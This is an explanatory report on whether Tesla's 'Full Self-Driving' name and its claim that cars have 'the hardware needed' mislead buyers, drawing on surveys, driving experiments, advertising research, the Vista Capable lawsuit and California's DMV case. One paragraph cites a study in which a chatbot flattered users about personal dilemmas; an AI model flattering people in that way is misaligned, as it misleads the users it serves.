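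Adding "(Supervised)" reduced errors by similar amounts in most groups, so the groups that made the most errors without it also made the most with it. The table shows the share of people who thought each activity was possible with "Full Self-Driving" and with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

| Group | Hands off the wheel | Watch TV on the built-in screen |
|---|---|---|
| Thought self-driving cars were on sale in the UK | 41%, then 34% | 30%, then 24% |
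| Thought they were not on sale | 31%, then 20% | 16%, then 9% |
| Had driven a car with driver assistance | 39%, then 29% | 25%, then 19% |
| Had driven, but never with driver assistance | 28%, then 18% | 11%, then 5% |

A quarter of the sample wrongly believed that self-driving cars were already on sale in the UK, and when Ipsos asked this group for brands, 53% named Tesla. The qualifier had the least effect on their answers to the question about the steering wheel. Carmakers most need to correct these people, because they already believe what the unqualified name suggests.

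Experience with driver assistance didn't prevent misunderstanding either. Moss and colleagues describe a group they call "The Confident but Mistaken", who claim to know the technology well but often get it wrong. They are more often men, under 35, well educated and in professional jobs. Among the 3% of respondents who said they knew a great deal about self-driving cars, 43% thought they could watch TV with "Full Self-Driving" on, and 37% still thought so with the qualifier. That 3% is only about 65 people, so these figures are rough, but they are far above the sample average.

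### The same car under two descriptions

Buyers usually learn more about a system than its name. In the AAA Foundation experiment, Jeremiah Singer and James Jenness of the research firm Westat trained 90 drivers from the Washington, D.C., area, none of whom had driven a car with a Level 2 system. The drivers learned to use Super Cruise in the same 2018 Cadillac, with its badges covered. Half were taught that the system was called "AutonoDrive", with materials that stressed its abilities and the driver's convenience, and half that it was called "DriveAssist", with materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Within each half, a third read a booklet, a third watched a video and a third rode with a researcher who demonstrated the system.

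Both sets of materials contained all the important safety information and nothing false, but they differed in emphasis. The DriveAssist booklet showed a driver with hands resting near the wheel, while the AutonoDrive booklet showed one smiling, with hands behind the head. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded energetic until he reached the system's limitations, which he read quickly and flatly.

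After the training, 88 of the 90 people chose the statement that they could take their hands off the wheel but had to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. The researchers who met them said many had arrived expecting something closer to a self-driving car, so the explanation seems to have corrected a misunderstanding.

It did much less to correct beliefs about what the car could do. Singer and Jenness described eight situations that could lead to a crash, such as a car moving over from the next lane or a deer walking towards the road. In all eight, the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the system would avoid the collision, although it probably would not in most of them. That group was also more likely to believe that the system reacted to vehicles beside and behind the car, though both sets of materials said it reacted only to vehicles ahead. Its members were more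 willing to eat, talk on a hand-held phone and drive faster than usual.

Each participant then drove about 31 miles on a quiet motorway with a researcher in the passenger seat. In the sections the researchers analysed, the AutonoDrive group kept both hands off the wheel 88% of the time and their feet away from the pedals 70% of the time, compared with 77% and 54% for the DriveAssist group. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so this was not misuse, but the difference shows that the description affected how people drove.

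Near the halfway point, the system handed control back to the driver without warning. In the AutonoDrive group, 23% took more than five seconds to take the wheel, compared with 6% in the DriveAssist group. This gap is the weakest of the key findings in the AAA Foundation's fact sheet. The researchers had chosen four seconds to separate good responses from bad ones, and by that measure the two groups did not differ significantly. Some drivers may also have waited for the researcher beside them to react.

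A half-hour drive did not correct people's mistaken beliefs, and it weakened the effect of the cautious materials. After the drive, 62% of the DriveAssist group wrongly thought the system would slow down for a tight bend if the set speed was too high, up from 27% before. The two groups now differed on only three of the eight crash situations, because the cautious group had become more confident. The drive had given people few chances to see the limits they had learned about. The AAA Foundation cites a similar result from an on-road study by Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in which people tended to forget the limitations they never encountered during ten drives with adaptive cruise control.

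People who had the live demonstration found it more useful than the others found the booklet or the video, but they were the least likely to take back control promptly and kept their feet away from the pedals the most. A carmaker that relies on test drives to explain its system may therefore raise buyers' confidence more than their understanding.

The experiment does not show how much of this the name caused, because the name, text, pictures and tone changed together. In a separate question, 42% of the AutonoDrive group thought that the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. Fortune misreported these figures as the shares of drivers who overestimated the system. The AutonoDrive group did overestimate the system, even though many of its members had noticed that the name was inflated, so a sales pitch may influence people even when they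 recognize that it exaggerates.

### Plain names and reminders on the dashboard

Education is only one way to get people to use these systems properly, as the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety notes in *Consumer Education and Training for Vehicle Automation* (2026). The car itself can also remind drivers of their role. Czupi and Shi (2025) tested such reminders at Germany's Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute (BASt) in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*.

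Thirty-seven of the institute's staff from outside its automotive engineering division watched videos of dashboard displays in March 2023. The videos covered seven systems, from Level 1 cruise control to a Level 4 system and remote driving. Nineteen of the staff saw descriptive names and, for most systems, a short reminder of the driver's role, such as "Assisted Mode" with "Please supervise and correct" for a Level 2 system. The other 18 saw marketing-style names without reminders, such as "Premium Cruise" for the same Level 2 system and "Ultimate Pilot" for a Level 3 one. Both groups had first read BASt's explanation of the three roles a person can have: driver, standby user and passenger.

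| What participants had to answer | Plain names and reminders | Marketing names |
|---|---|---|
| What is my role? | 73% right | 50% right |
| Who does the driving? | 68% right | 53% right |
| How may I behave? | 68% right | 51% right |
| Which of six activities, such as napping, are allowed? | 53% right | 44% right |

The differences on the first three questions are unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference on the last could be. The plain displays helped people understand their role in general, but did not clearly help them decide whether they could watch a film. The advantage was especially large for the Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving. Czupi and Shi suggest this is because people find it odd to let go of the wheel and still be responsible for the car. When participants ranked the names by level of automation, six of the 19 with plain names got them all right, and none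 of the other 18 did.

Participants in the marketing group had read an account of the three roles at the start of the session, but they still got their own role wrong half the time. A general explanation seems to have limited use if the name on the screen doesn't indicate which part applies.

This was a small pretest for a later study on the road, so the direction of the results matters more than the exact figures. The staff of a road research institute, even those outside its engineering division, may know more about driving than the average buyer. The design also doesn't separate the effect of the names from that of the reminders, and more than half of the group with plain names said they used the reminders to answer. The plain names were in German and the marketing names in English. Carmakers do use English names in Germany, so the comparison is realistic, but some of the gap may come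 from translation.

### Small print in other kinds of advertising

The most useful research on small print concerns testimonials, in which satisfied customers describe their results and the advertiser warns that others may not do as well. Business professors Manoj Hastak and Michael Mazis ran two studies for the FTC on such advertisements. *The Effect of Consumer Testimonials and Disclosures on Ad Communication* (2003) used a dietary supplement booklet made up entirely of testimonials. *Effects of Consumer Testimonials* (2004) used print advertisements for weight-loss products, supplements and business opportunities.

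The warnings did little, according to The Tan Sheet's trade-press report *Disclosure Statements In Testimonial Ads Largely Ineffective*. According to The Eagle's *Campus brief* (2007), Hastak told a reporter that most people seemed to expect the same results as the customers in the advertisement, despite the warning that those results might not be typical. The FTC later revised its guidelines to make advertisers who use testimonials state what results buyers typically get.

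That change is relevant to car advertising because a warning that results may vary gives the reader no alternative to the claim, whereas a typical result does. Tesla's old qualifier, that self-driving depended on software validation and on regulatory approval that "may vary widely by jurisdiction", was similarly vague. "Supervised" is better placed than small print because it is part of the name, which may be why it had some effect.

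How explicit a warning is also seems to matter. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot that flattered them. A basic label identifying the chatbot as AI did not measurably change their opinion of it. Labels that warned of the flattery or its effects lowered their trust, but by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Chatbots are very different from cars, but the result suggests that even a clear warning may change opinions only slightly.

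### The wordings that did best

In the British survey, more people answered correctly about a system with a one-sentence description than about any brand name. Ipsos asked people to imagine a clear, dry day on a motorway with Cruise Control on, told them that it "maintains a set speed", and asked how much attention the driver had to pay. Of those asked, 62% correctly answered full attention, compared with 36% for "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". But 27% were wrong and 11% didn't know, although cruise control does not steer. For Adaptive Cruise Control, also with a description, 55% were right and 27% wrong.

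If about a quarter of people underestimate the attention that cruise control needs, then perhaps more than half of the 44% who were wrong about "Full Self-Driving" would have been wrong about any system. The comparison is loose, because only the cruise control question came with a scene. Even so, it would be unfair to blame Tesla's wording for every wrong answer.

A concrete example also helped people judge legal responsibility. Ipsos described a driver with Autopilot on who looks down to answer a text message and bumps into a coach. Two thirds of respondents held the driver primarily responsible, 9% blamed the carmaker and 19% didn't know. When Ipsos had asked earlier without an example, only 45% thought an Autopilot driver had full responsibility. "Primarily" is a lower standard than "full", so the example doesn't explain all of the difference.

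Greg Brannon of AAA told Fortune that he hoped carmakers would use standard names for individual features beneath their own brand names. The British results partly support this idea, because a plain name may leave people no better informed but seldom leads them to expect a car that drives itself. Only 34% of respondents could pick out what Lane Keeping Assist does, but most of those who got it wrong underestimated the feature, which is the safer mistake. Of all respondents, 37% thought it just warns the driver, and only 12% thought it controls steering and speed on motorways.

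The cautious wordings in the two experiments also left some people mistaken. After their drive, 16% of the DriveAssist group still thought the system reacted to vehicles alongside, compared with 56% of the AutonoDrive group. In the German test, people given plain names and reminders gave the wrong answer about their role 27% of the time.

### Why a belief about the future can survive

The British survey and both driving experiments dealt with what a system does, and what its driver must do, while it is on. The hardware claim is about what the car will be able to do later, and it implies that the car needs only better software to drive itself. A buyer can therefore accept every warning about the current software, including that they must supervise the car, and still believe the claim. They might even take the need for supervision as a sign that the software is unfinished.

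Fortune pointed out in 2020 that Tesla was telling drivers its software required "active driver supervision" while Musk was predicting that the same software would eventually need no human oversight. Both statements could be true, but the prediction is the one that would persuade somebody to pay thousands of dollars for software that did not yet exist.

The AAA Foundation experiment is the closest evidence on how separate these beliefs can be. Nearly everyone in it knew what the driver had to do, yet the two groups had very different ideas of what the car could do. If knowing the driver's duty did not correct people's view of the car in front of them, it is unlikely to correct their view of the same car after several years of updates. This is an inference, because none of these researchers asked about future updates.

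"Supervised" may even strengthen the expectation, since a buyer could reasonably assume that an unsupervised version will follow. Tesla uses "Unsupervised" for the software in its taxis. The qualifier also came too late for many owners, because Tesla added it to the American name only in 2024, more than seven years after Thomas LoSavio paid for his package.

To correct the belief, a qualifier would have to address the forecast itself. In 2016 Tesla could have told buyers that the car's computer might prove too weak, and whether Tesla would then replace it for free. This would have given buyers something definite to believe in place of the claim, as stating the typical result does in a testimonial advertisement.

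## What does a buyer infer from the hardware claim itself?

No published study appears to have tested how buyers interpret Tesla's hardware claim. The closest evidence comes from experiments on other advertisements, a lawsuit over computers labelled "Windows Vista Capable", and the accounts of a few Tesla customers. This evidence suggests that many buyers would expect the car to drive itself after a software update, with no new parts. It doesn't show how many, although a fairly cheap experiment could.

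### Four ways to read the sentence

From 2016 to 2024, Tesla stated on its Autopilot page that all its cars "have the hardware needed for full self-driving capability". A buyer could read that in at least four ways, each leading to different expectations about money, time and risk.

| Reading | What the buyer expects to pay later | When the car will drive itself | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
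| Ready now: the car drives itself on delivery | Nothing | Already | An ordinary fault |
| Update only: it will drive itself after a software update, with no new parts | At most the price of the software | When the maker finishes the software | The software is late or never comes |
| Some parts: it has equipment that self-driving needs, but may need more | Perhaps a new computer or new cameras | Unknown | The software never comes, or the car cannot run it |
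| Sales talk: the maker is boasting | Nothing | The buyer has no date in mind | Nothing, because the buyer has not relied on it |

Of the possible readings, the hardest to keep believing is that the car can already drive itself. Tesla's qualifier about software validation appeared on the same page, and one test drive would correct the mistake. Some people probably believed it anyway, since about a fifth of the American vehicle owners J.D. Power surveyed in 2021 thought a fully self-driving car was already on sale.

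"The hardware needed" normally means all of the hardware needed, just as a kit with "the tools needed to fit a tap" should include the spanner. An engineer might prefer to read it as "some parts", because nobody can be sure what equipment an unwritten program will need. But Tesla's wording didn't express that doubt, so a buyer would have had to supply it to assume that Tesla might need to add a computer later.

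Whether a buyer reads the sentence as "update only" or "some parts" makes a large difference to what the FSD package is worth to them. An owner gets a self-driving car only if the maker finishes the software and the car can run it, so the chance of success is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second, given the first. Suppose, with invented figures, that self-driving would be worth $10,000 to a buyer who thinks the software has an 80% chance of arriving while they own the car. If they read the sentence as "update only", they treat the hardware as certain, and the prospect is worth 80% of $10,000, or $8,000. If they read it as "some parts" and give the hardware an even chance of being good enough, the prospect is worth $4,000. At a price of $6,000, only the "update only" buyer should pay, leaving aside the driver-assistance features that come with the package.

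Timing matters as well, because a buyer who sells the car after six years gets nothing from software that arrives in the seventh. The hardware claim includes no date, so buyers have to get one elsewhere, such as from Musk's promises, or guess how long software usually takes.

### Why the software sounds like the small part

When a seller says that one of two requirements is met, people tend to assume that the other is easy to meet. If a landlord says that a flat has the wiring for fast broadband, the tenant expects to be able to order the service soon, and would not suspect that nobody had yet worked out how to send data down the wires.

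Buyers' experience with phones and computers encourages the same assumption. Software updates arrive overnight and are usually free, but replacing a slow processor or a poor camera means buying another device. So someone buying an expensive machine worries mainly that its hardware will be out of date. A hardware claim removes that worry, along with a reason to wait for next year's model.

That experience is a poor guide here because it concerns delivering software, which is easy, rather than writing it. The hardware that sounded finished was the easier part, since in 2016 Tesla could buy cameras and chips from suppliers but still had to write the driving program.

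Not every buyer would make the mistake of expecting the software soon. Some of Tesla's early customers were surely programmers, who know that software can take far longer to develop than the machine it runs on. But a programmer could expect a ten-year wait and still hold the "update only" reading, that the car will need no new parts. Knowing that software is hard doesn't help a buyer judge whether the computer is powerful enough.

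### Implied claims in other advertisements

Psychologists have studied how people fill gaps in advertisements since the 1970s. Richard Jackson Harris of Kansas State University published an early experiment in 1977, and he describes how such experiments worked in *Cognitive Psychology and Applied Linguistics*. Students heard 24 short recorded commercials for invented products. The advertiser stated a claim outright in half of them and only implied it in the rest. In the direct version for a cold remedy called Eradicold, the advertiser said the pills would get you through the winter without colds. In the implied version, the advertiser gave two adjacent instructions, to get through the winter without colds and to take the pills, and left listeners to connect them.

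The students then judged from memory whether 48 sentences were true, on a scale from 1 to 5. They remembered implications as facts and often could not tell whether a commercial had stated a claim or implied it. Harris's explanation is that people store an interpretation of what they hear, built partly from what they already know, and forget which part they added. Many who hear that a prisoner "was able to escape" later remember that he escaped.

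Having the right hardware is a condition for self-driving, just as being able to escape is a condition for escaping. In both cases, a listener told that the condition is met may infer the result. Tesla also put the package's name, the hardware sentence and a description of future journeys on one page, and a reader could connect them as Harris's students connected the pills with the winter.

A later study, *An Experimental Test of the Relationship of Advertising Language to the Strength* (Harris, McCoy and colleagues, 1987), shows the size of the effect more clearly. In it, 103 students read a story about someone driving through town past billboards and listening to the radio. The story contained eight direct slogans ("cures the flu") and eight implied ones ("fights the flu"). In a multiple-choice test afterwards, students who had read an implied slogan chose a direct claim 45% of the time.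 Students who had read a direct slogan made the opposite error 33% of the time.

So a good part of the 45% was forgetting, which weakened some claims and strengthened others. The tendency to strengthen claims is the difference between the two error rates, about 11 percentage points. When the students had to fill in missing words instead, those who had read an implied slogan were about as likely to write a direct claim as an implied one. Two follow-up experiments, with 39 and 35 students, gave the same pattern. *Memory for Implied Versus Directly Stated Advertising Claims* (Harris, Trusty and colleagues, 1989) also reports it, from a multiple-choice test.

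Harris also tried to teach students to avoid the error. Warning them made no difference to their answers, but a short training session helped as long as they practised spotting unwarranted inferences aloud. Few car buyers will have had such practice.

Burke, DeSarbo and colleagues (1988), in *Deception by implication*, developed a computer-based procedure to measure how far an advertisement deceives people about a product. They used it to test kinds of wording that earlier research had suspected of making a brand seem to perform unrealistically well. Hastak and Mazis (2011), in a different article with the same main title, classify advertising and labelling claims that are truthful but misleading. The hardware claim doesn't fit this classification for HW2 and HW3, because it was false for both. For HW4, it may turn out to be true but still mislead some buyers about how soon or how widely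 the car will drive itself.

The most relevant finding for car buyers is that how hard people think about an advertisement affects which claims mislead them. Johar's *Consumer Involvement and Deception from Implied Advertising Claims* reports two experiments comparing people who were highly involved in processing an advertisement with people who were less involved. The highly involved people were misled by incomplete comparisons, such as a claim that a detergent gets clothes "cleaner" with no mention of cleaner than what, because they completed the comparison themselves as they read. Only the less involved people were misled by an inconspicuous qualification, which takes careful reading to spot.

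Someone choosing a $5,000 option is presumably highly involved. If Johar's results carry over, they will probably notice the line about validation and regulatory approval, and will also fill in whatever the advertiser left unsaid. Careful reading would then not protect them from being misled by the hardware sentence. But this is an extrapolation, since the hardware sentence is not a comparison.

All of these experiments differ greatly from a car sale. The samples were small and mostly made up of students. In *The effectiveness of different types of pragmatic implications found in commercials to mislead subjects*, Searleman and Carter (1988) had 40 students judge 16 taped commercials. The students spent minutes on products they were not buying, while a car buyer may spend weeks reading reviews, many of which would have said that Teslas needed a driver. On the other hand, someone who buys a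 cold remedy can find out within months whether it worked, and Tesla's customers had no comparable way to check the hardware claim.

### "Windows Vista Capable"

The nearest precedent from real product sales is the "Windows Vista Capable" sticker on personal computers. Microsoft had planned to release Vista, the successor to Windows XP, in March 2006 but delayed it until early 2007. Microsoft and the computer makers feared that people would put off buying a new machine until after the Christmas season, so Microsoft let makers such as Dell and Sony put the sticker on computers that still ran XP.

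Microsoft sold Vista in four versions. A computer with only the "Vista capable" sticker could generally run just the cheapest, Home Basic, which lacked Aero, the graphical interface Microsoft used to promote Vista. Buyers sued. Dorf on Law's *Windows Vista Class Action* (2007), a law blog post, explained that "Vista capable" could mean capable of everything Microsoft advertised Vista as doing, or merely capable of running something called Vista. The sticker was accurate only in the second sense, so it would mislead buyers who assumed the first. In *Kelley v. Microsoft Corporation* (2008), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington listed, as one of the questions common to all the buyers, whether people would reasonably take "capable" to mean capable of running any version.

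Microsoft had a reasonable defence. Better computers carried a different sticker, "Premium Ready", and Microsoft explained the difference in a press release, on a website, and in brochures and display cards it gave to shops. But its own staff had worried that customers would be confused, and computer makers and retailers complained that it had been a mistake to let Home Basic machines carry the "Capable" label. Jim Allchin, a Microsoft executive, wrote to colleagues that "we are going to be misleading customers with the Capable Program". He expected customers to believe that a machine with that label would run Vista's core features.

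In *Kelley v. Microsoft Corporation* (2009), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington rejected Microsoft's argument that Home Basic really was a kind of Vista. The issue was whether the label could deceive a substantial part of the public. The judge thought the internal messages raised a serious question about that and refused to decide the case in Microsoft's favour without a trial.

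With both the Vista stickers and the hardware claims, the seller described a machine as ready for software that was not yet on sale, and gave customers a reason to buy now instead of waiting. The differences mostly make Tesla's claim harder for a buyer to interpret. Microsoft released Vista within about a year of the first stickers, so buyers soon found out what "capable" had meant. Their computers did run a product called Vista, and the dispute was over which version they had been led to expect. Owners of HW3 cars have received no version of unsupervised driving. A shopper in 2006 might also have noticed that some computers had a better sticker, a clue that "capable" was not the highest grade, whereas Tesla used the same sentence for every car it built.

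The case also calls for caution about evidence of how buyers read a claim, because the two buyers who led the lawsuit gave different accounts. Dianne Kelley admitted that she had not known about the sticker when she bought her laptop, so she inferred nothing from it. Kenneth Hansen said he had ordered his computer because "it would handle Vista", and was relieved to see the sticker when it arrived. He remembered Microsoft's marketing materials, but knew only to look for the word "Vista". His reading was the broad one, or close to it.

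Because buyers differed in this way, the judge would not let them sue as a group on the theory that the sticker had deceived them. She instead let them try to prove that the sticker had raised demand, and so the price everyone paid. Their economist, Keith Leffler, did not measure any change in demand or price or survey buyers. He relied partly on documents in which Microsoft described its aims, and the judge objected that this assumed Microsoft had achieved them. Other things had also affected prices. Kelley, for example, had bought her laptop for $200 off in a day-after-Thanksgiving sale. In February 2009 the judge broke up the class and left the buyers to sue individually.

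In another order that year, the US District Court for the Western District of Washington held that the buyers had not shown that WDDM, a technical requirement for graphics, was material to how Vista functioned. To win, they had to connect the lowered specification to something the computer would do for its owner.

Allchin's message is useful evidence of what a well-informed insider expected customers to think, but it cannot show how many of them thought it or what they would otherwise have paid. Musk's admissions about HW3 are similarly limited, because they are evidence of whether the claim was true, not of how buyers understood it.

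### What Tesla's customers have said

Thomas LoSavio gave the fullest account by a Tesla buyer. He told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that he had spent "considerable time exploring the Tesla website" before he paid. He had read the hardware claim, but he expected the software within a year or two because of separate statements that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the United States.

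The hardware claim persuaded him that the car was equipped to drive itself, and the cross-country promise gave him a date. Together they led him to the "update only" reading with a short wait. A buyer who saw only the hardware claim might have read it the same way but expected a longer wait.

LoSavio's account is an allegation in a lawsuit, written more than five years after he paid, and he stands to gain if the court agrees that he was misled. His purchase supports his account to some extent. The FSD package was then mainly a bet on future software, and someone who thought the car might need a new computer first would have had little reason to buy it. But someone who liked to gamble on new technology might have bought it anyway.

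Tesla, however, pointed to a handful of customers who testified that they took the hardware claim as "mere puffery", the "sales talk" reading. The judge held that their testimony did not undermine the owners' case, because the legal test is how a reasonable consumer would take the claim. The testimony still shows that some buyers discounted the claim entirely. But with so few witnesses, whom Tesla had every reason to choose carefully, it can't establish whether 5% of customers or half of them read the claim this way.

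The owners relied on Gerald Goldhaber, a marketing expert with 47 years' experience. He argued that the hardware claim would matter to an ordinary buyer because Tesla and Musk were credible speakers on the subject, they repeated a consistent message through many channels, the claim concerned the central quality of the product, and the promise was clear. The judge accepted his opinion even though he had not surveyed any consumers, because the case was still at an early stage.

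Goldhaber gives mostly sensible reasons why buyers would believe the claim and care about it, but these do not establish which of the four readings buyers gave it. He also said that people would not have spent thousands of dollars had they known that the car needed repeated intervention by a Tesla engineer to avoid accidents. But a buyer could accept that the car drove this way at the time and still believe that the cameras and computer were sufficient and that Tesla's programmers would fix the rest.

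The judge herself inferred that videos, news reports and word of mouth would reinforce Tesla's "core message that full-self driving capability is on the horizon". That message is close to "update only" and includes the idea that the wait would be short. Hers is a plausible reading by an intelligent outsider, but a jury, if there is one, may see it differently.

### Polls that come close

Several polls have asked about something close to the hardware claim. One, by the American insurance marketplace Policygenius, used half of Tesla's phrase. Automotive Fleet's *Most Americans Wary of Sharing Road with Self-Driving Equipped Cars* reports that 33% of Americans said even a car with "full self-driving capability" would require constant attention. Yet 76% understood that nobody could buy a true self-driving car, and the other 24% believed they could already buy one that let them take their eyes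 off the road.

These answers are consistent if many people take "full self-driving capability" to mean real self-driving and also know that it has not arrived. Because they know the car cannot drive itself today, such people could easily adopt the "update only" reading when told that it has the hardware needed for that capability. The poll did not test this, since it did not mention hardware. The report of the poll also doesn't make clear what the other 67% answered, and some may have been unsure.

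CleanTechnica reported an August 2025 survey of more than 8,000 American consumers by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, which asked about Tesla's marketing and equipment. CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Is Deeply Unpopular, Survey Shows* gives these results:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does FSD make you more or less likely to buy a Tesla? | 14% more likely, 35% less likely, 51% no difference |
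| Should rules require Tesla's advertisements to show proper use of Autopilot and FSD? | 78% yes |
| What sensors should autonomous vehicles use? | 70% lidar and cameras, 3% cameras alone |

The survey measured attitudes, probably including attitudes to Musk, and not how people understood any advertisement. The first result does not show that the claim was immaterial, because a claim that puts off a third of the public can still persuade the people who go on to buy, and 14% of American consumers is many possible customers.

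The answers about sensors suggest that people care which hardware a self-driving car has, once they are asked to choose. A buyer who thought such a car should have lidar could have seen Tesla's list of cameras and doubted the claim, or taken Tesla's word that the cameras were enough, since the company presumably knew more than they did. The second response seems more likely in 2016, when few people had heard of lidar, but this is a guess.

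### Advertising and blame

Stewart's 2026 dissertation, *Acceptance of Self-Driving Vehicles in the United States*, tested whether a carmaker's advertising changes how people judge an accident. Stewart showed 403 American adults four incidents involving a car in self-driving mode. In one, the car failed to recognise a vandalised stop sign, drove into a junction and hit another car. The display had shown the mistake, but the driver had not reacted. Most participants put the primary blame on the driver.

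Stewart then asked them to suppose that the maker's commercials had shown the feature letting the driver multitask and stop concentrating on the road. A majority said this would make the maker more to blame. In three of the four incidents, people more familiar with self-driving cars were significantly more likely to say so.

This shows that people think a maker should answer for what its advertisements lead drivers to do. The result probably overstates the effect, because Stewart gave everyone the extra information after their first answer and asked how it would change their opinion. He could have shown the commercials to half the people and compared the groups. He also tested a commercial about multitasking, which concerns how the driver may behave today, while Tesla's hardware sentence concerns what the car might do later. A juror could blame the maker heavily for the commercial and think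 the hardware sentence irrelevant to a crash but highly relevant to a refund.

Stewart also asked how much extra people would pay for a car that drove itself safely without supervision, and separately for one they had to supervise. A buyer who believes the "update only" reading pays for a supervised car but expects it to become an unsupervised one. Nobody seems to have asked how much extra people would pay for a car with that expectation.

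### A copy test that would settle it

A copy test would answer the question this evidence leaves open. Researchers show the advertisement to one randomly chosen group and a changed version to another, then compare what each group believes.

The participants should be people who are considering a new car and might pay for an expensive option, because the claim could affect them. One group would see a copy of Tesla's Autopilot page that includes the hardware sentence. The control group would see the same page, with the same pictures, package name, price and qualifier, but a plain description of the equipment would replace the hardware sentence. It could read: "Every car has eight cameras and a computer that processes their images. Tesla can update the car's software wirelessly." This description mentions the same parts and omits only the assurance that they are enough.

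Other control texts would be worse. If the researchers deleted the sentence, the control group would know less about the car, and any difference might come from that. If they replaced it with a warning that the computer might prove too weak, they would also be measuring the effect of the warning, and would exaggerate the difference. They should test the warning on a third group, to find out whether it would have corrected the impression.

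After reading the page, participants would first say in their own words what it told them about the car, because seeing a list of answers first can give people ideas. Johar's work suggests that less involved people sometimes complete an unfinished claim only when a researcher questions them, which makes it look as though the advertisement deceived them. Participants would then choose from a randomly ordered list the statement closest to what they expected. The figures below are invented to show what the result might look like with 400 people in each group.

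| Which is closest to what you expect? (invented figures) | Saw the hardware sentence | Saw the plain description |
|---|---|---|
| The car can drive itself now | 8% | 6% |
| It will drive itself after a software update, with no new parts | 55% | 25% |
| It has some of the parts it would need, and may need others | 15% | 34% |
| The company is only promoting the car | 12% | 20% |
| Don't know | 10% | 15% |

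The important row is the one about the software update, where the difference is 55% minus 25%, or 30 percentage points. The 95% margin of error for a difference between two groups of this size is

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 400 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.065,

or about 6.5 points either way. The true difference would then very probably lie between 23.5 and 36.5 points, far from zero. With only 100 people in each group the margin would be about 13 points, still small enough for a gap of 30 but too large for a gap of 10.

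In a hypothetical survey, 55% of buyers who see the hardware sentence expect an update to be enough for full self-driving, compared with 25% of a control group who don't see it. The control group's belief comes from other sources, such as the package's name, Tesla's reputation or something they have read. The sentence therefore gives the belief to about three buyers in ten, rather than all 55%. The FTC doesn't need a majority to find an advertisement deceptive, so if the belief was false, this result would be strong evidence against the wording.

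The result could also favour Tesla. If 55% of the first group and 52% of the control group expected an update to be enough, the hardware sentence would have had almost no effect. The package's name might still mislead people. Researchers could check this by showing two more groups the same pages with a plain name such as "Driver Assistance Package".

Researchers could also ask each person when they expected the car to drive itself, then offer the package at a price chosen at random from several and ask whether they would buy it. Fixed prices work better than an open question. Stewart let people type any amount and had to discard 32 answers between $50,000 and $400,000 for one analysis. A difference in willingness to buy would be the kind of figure that the Vista buyers lacked.

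The main difficulty is that many people now know that robotaxis exist, and some know that Musk has called HW3 inadequate, so their answers would not match those of the first buyers in 2016. Researchers could invent a car brand, as the AAA Foundation's experiment invented names for Super Cruise, to remove most of what people know about Tesla. But this would also remove Musk, whose credibility Goldhaber considers one reason buyers relied on the claim. The best plan may be to run the test with both Tesla's name and an invented one. Musk's November 2026 statement that HW4 is "enough to solve superhuman driving" would be easier to study, because the people who might act on it are choosing their cars now.

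## What have California's regulator and the US courts decided?

In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled that Tesla had misled the public with two product names and with a sentence about trips that needed no action from the driver. The DMV did not bring charges over the hardware claim. Thomas LoSavio and other owners are suing Tesla over that claim in federal court, but after four years the case has not reached trial. In October 2026 an appeals court stopped California buyers from suing as a group. Neither the DMV's ruling nor the lawsuit has settled whether the hardware claim was deceptive.

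| | The DMV's case | The buyers' lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who brought it | The state agency that licenses Tesla | Owners who paid for the FSD package |
| Words at issue | "Autopilot", "Full Self-Driving Capability" and descriptions of driverless trips | Cars "have the hardware needed for full self-driving capability", and the promised cross-country drive |
| What they wanted | Suspension or loss of Tesla's licences, and restitution | Refunds, and an order against repeating the hardware claim |
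| Position in early December 2026 | The DMV found a violation, and Tesla changed its marketing to avoid a suspension | No trial, and no certified class |

### What the DMV objected to

The DMV licenses both carmakers and car dealers. Tesla holds both kinds of licence, because it builds cars in Fremont and sells them directly. The agency began investigating Tesla's advertising in May 2021 and brought charges in July 2022. In the California DMV's *Accusation* (2022), it objected to four things on Tesla's website, which it had checked on one date in May 2021 and four in June and July 2022:

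- the name "Autopilot";
- the name "Full Self-Driving Capability";
- a sentence describing a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat";
- a passage telling owners that they need only get in and name a destination, and that the car would drive there, park itself and return when called by phone.

The DMV argued that these words described an autonomous vehicle, but no Tesla with those features was autonomous. The website also included a disclaimer that the features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". The DMV argued that the disclaimer did not cure the violation, because it contradicted the names and the contradiction was itself misleading.

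The DMV left out the hardware sentence, although it was on Tesla's Autopilot page on all five dates. The agency did not explain why, but the other statements were much easier to disprove because Tesla conceded in its disclaimer that the cars were not autonomous. To prove that the hardware was inadequate, the DMV would have needed engineers to testify about what software that did not yet exist would require. Musk's public admission about HW3 came two and a half years later.

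### Tesla's defences

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023), Tesla argued in December 2023 that the DMV had known about the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2016, and that the company had relied on the agency's "implicit approval" of both. This has some force as a complaint about fairness, since Tesla had built its brand around the names by the time the DMV acted. But it is a weak answer to the false-advertising charge, because a name can mislead buyers whether or not the DMV objected to it earlier.

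Tesla also argued that the state's rules restricted "constitutionally protected speech that is truthful and nonmisleading". This defence could not succeed on its own, because it covered Tesla's wording only if the wording was truthful and not misleading, which the DMV's case was going to decide anyway.

At a hearing on 7 June 2024, Tesla's lawyers made two further arguments, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). They said that Tesla had disclosed many times that drivers must supervise the features, and that "capability" referred to the future, when software updates would enable the cars to drive themselves. Juliet Cox, the administrative law judge in charge of the case, declined to dismiss it before the DMV had presented its evidence.

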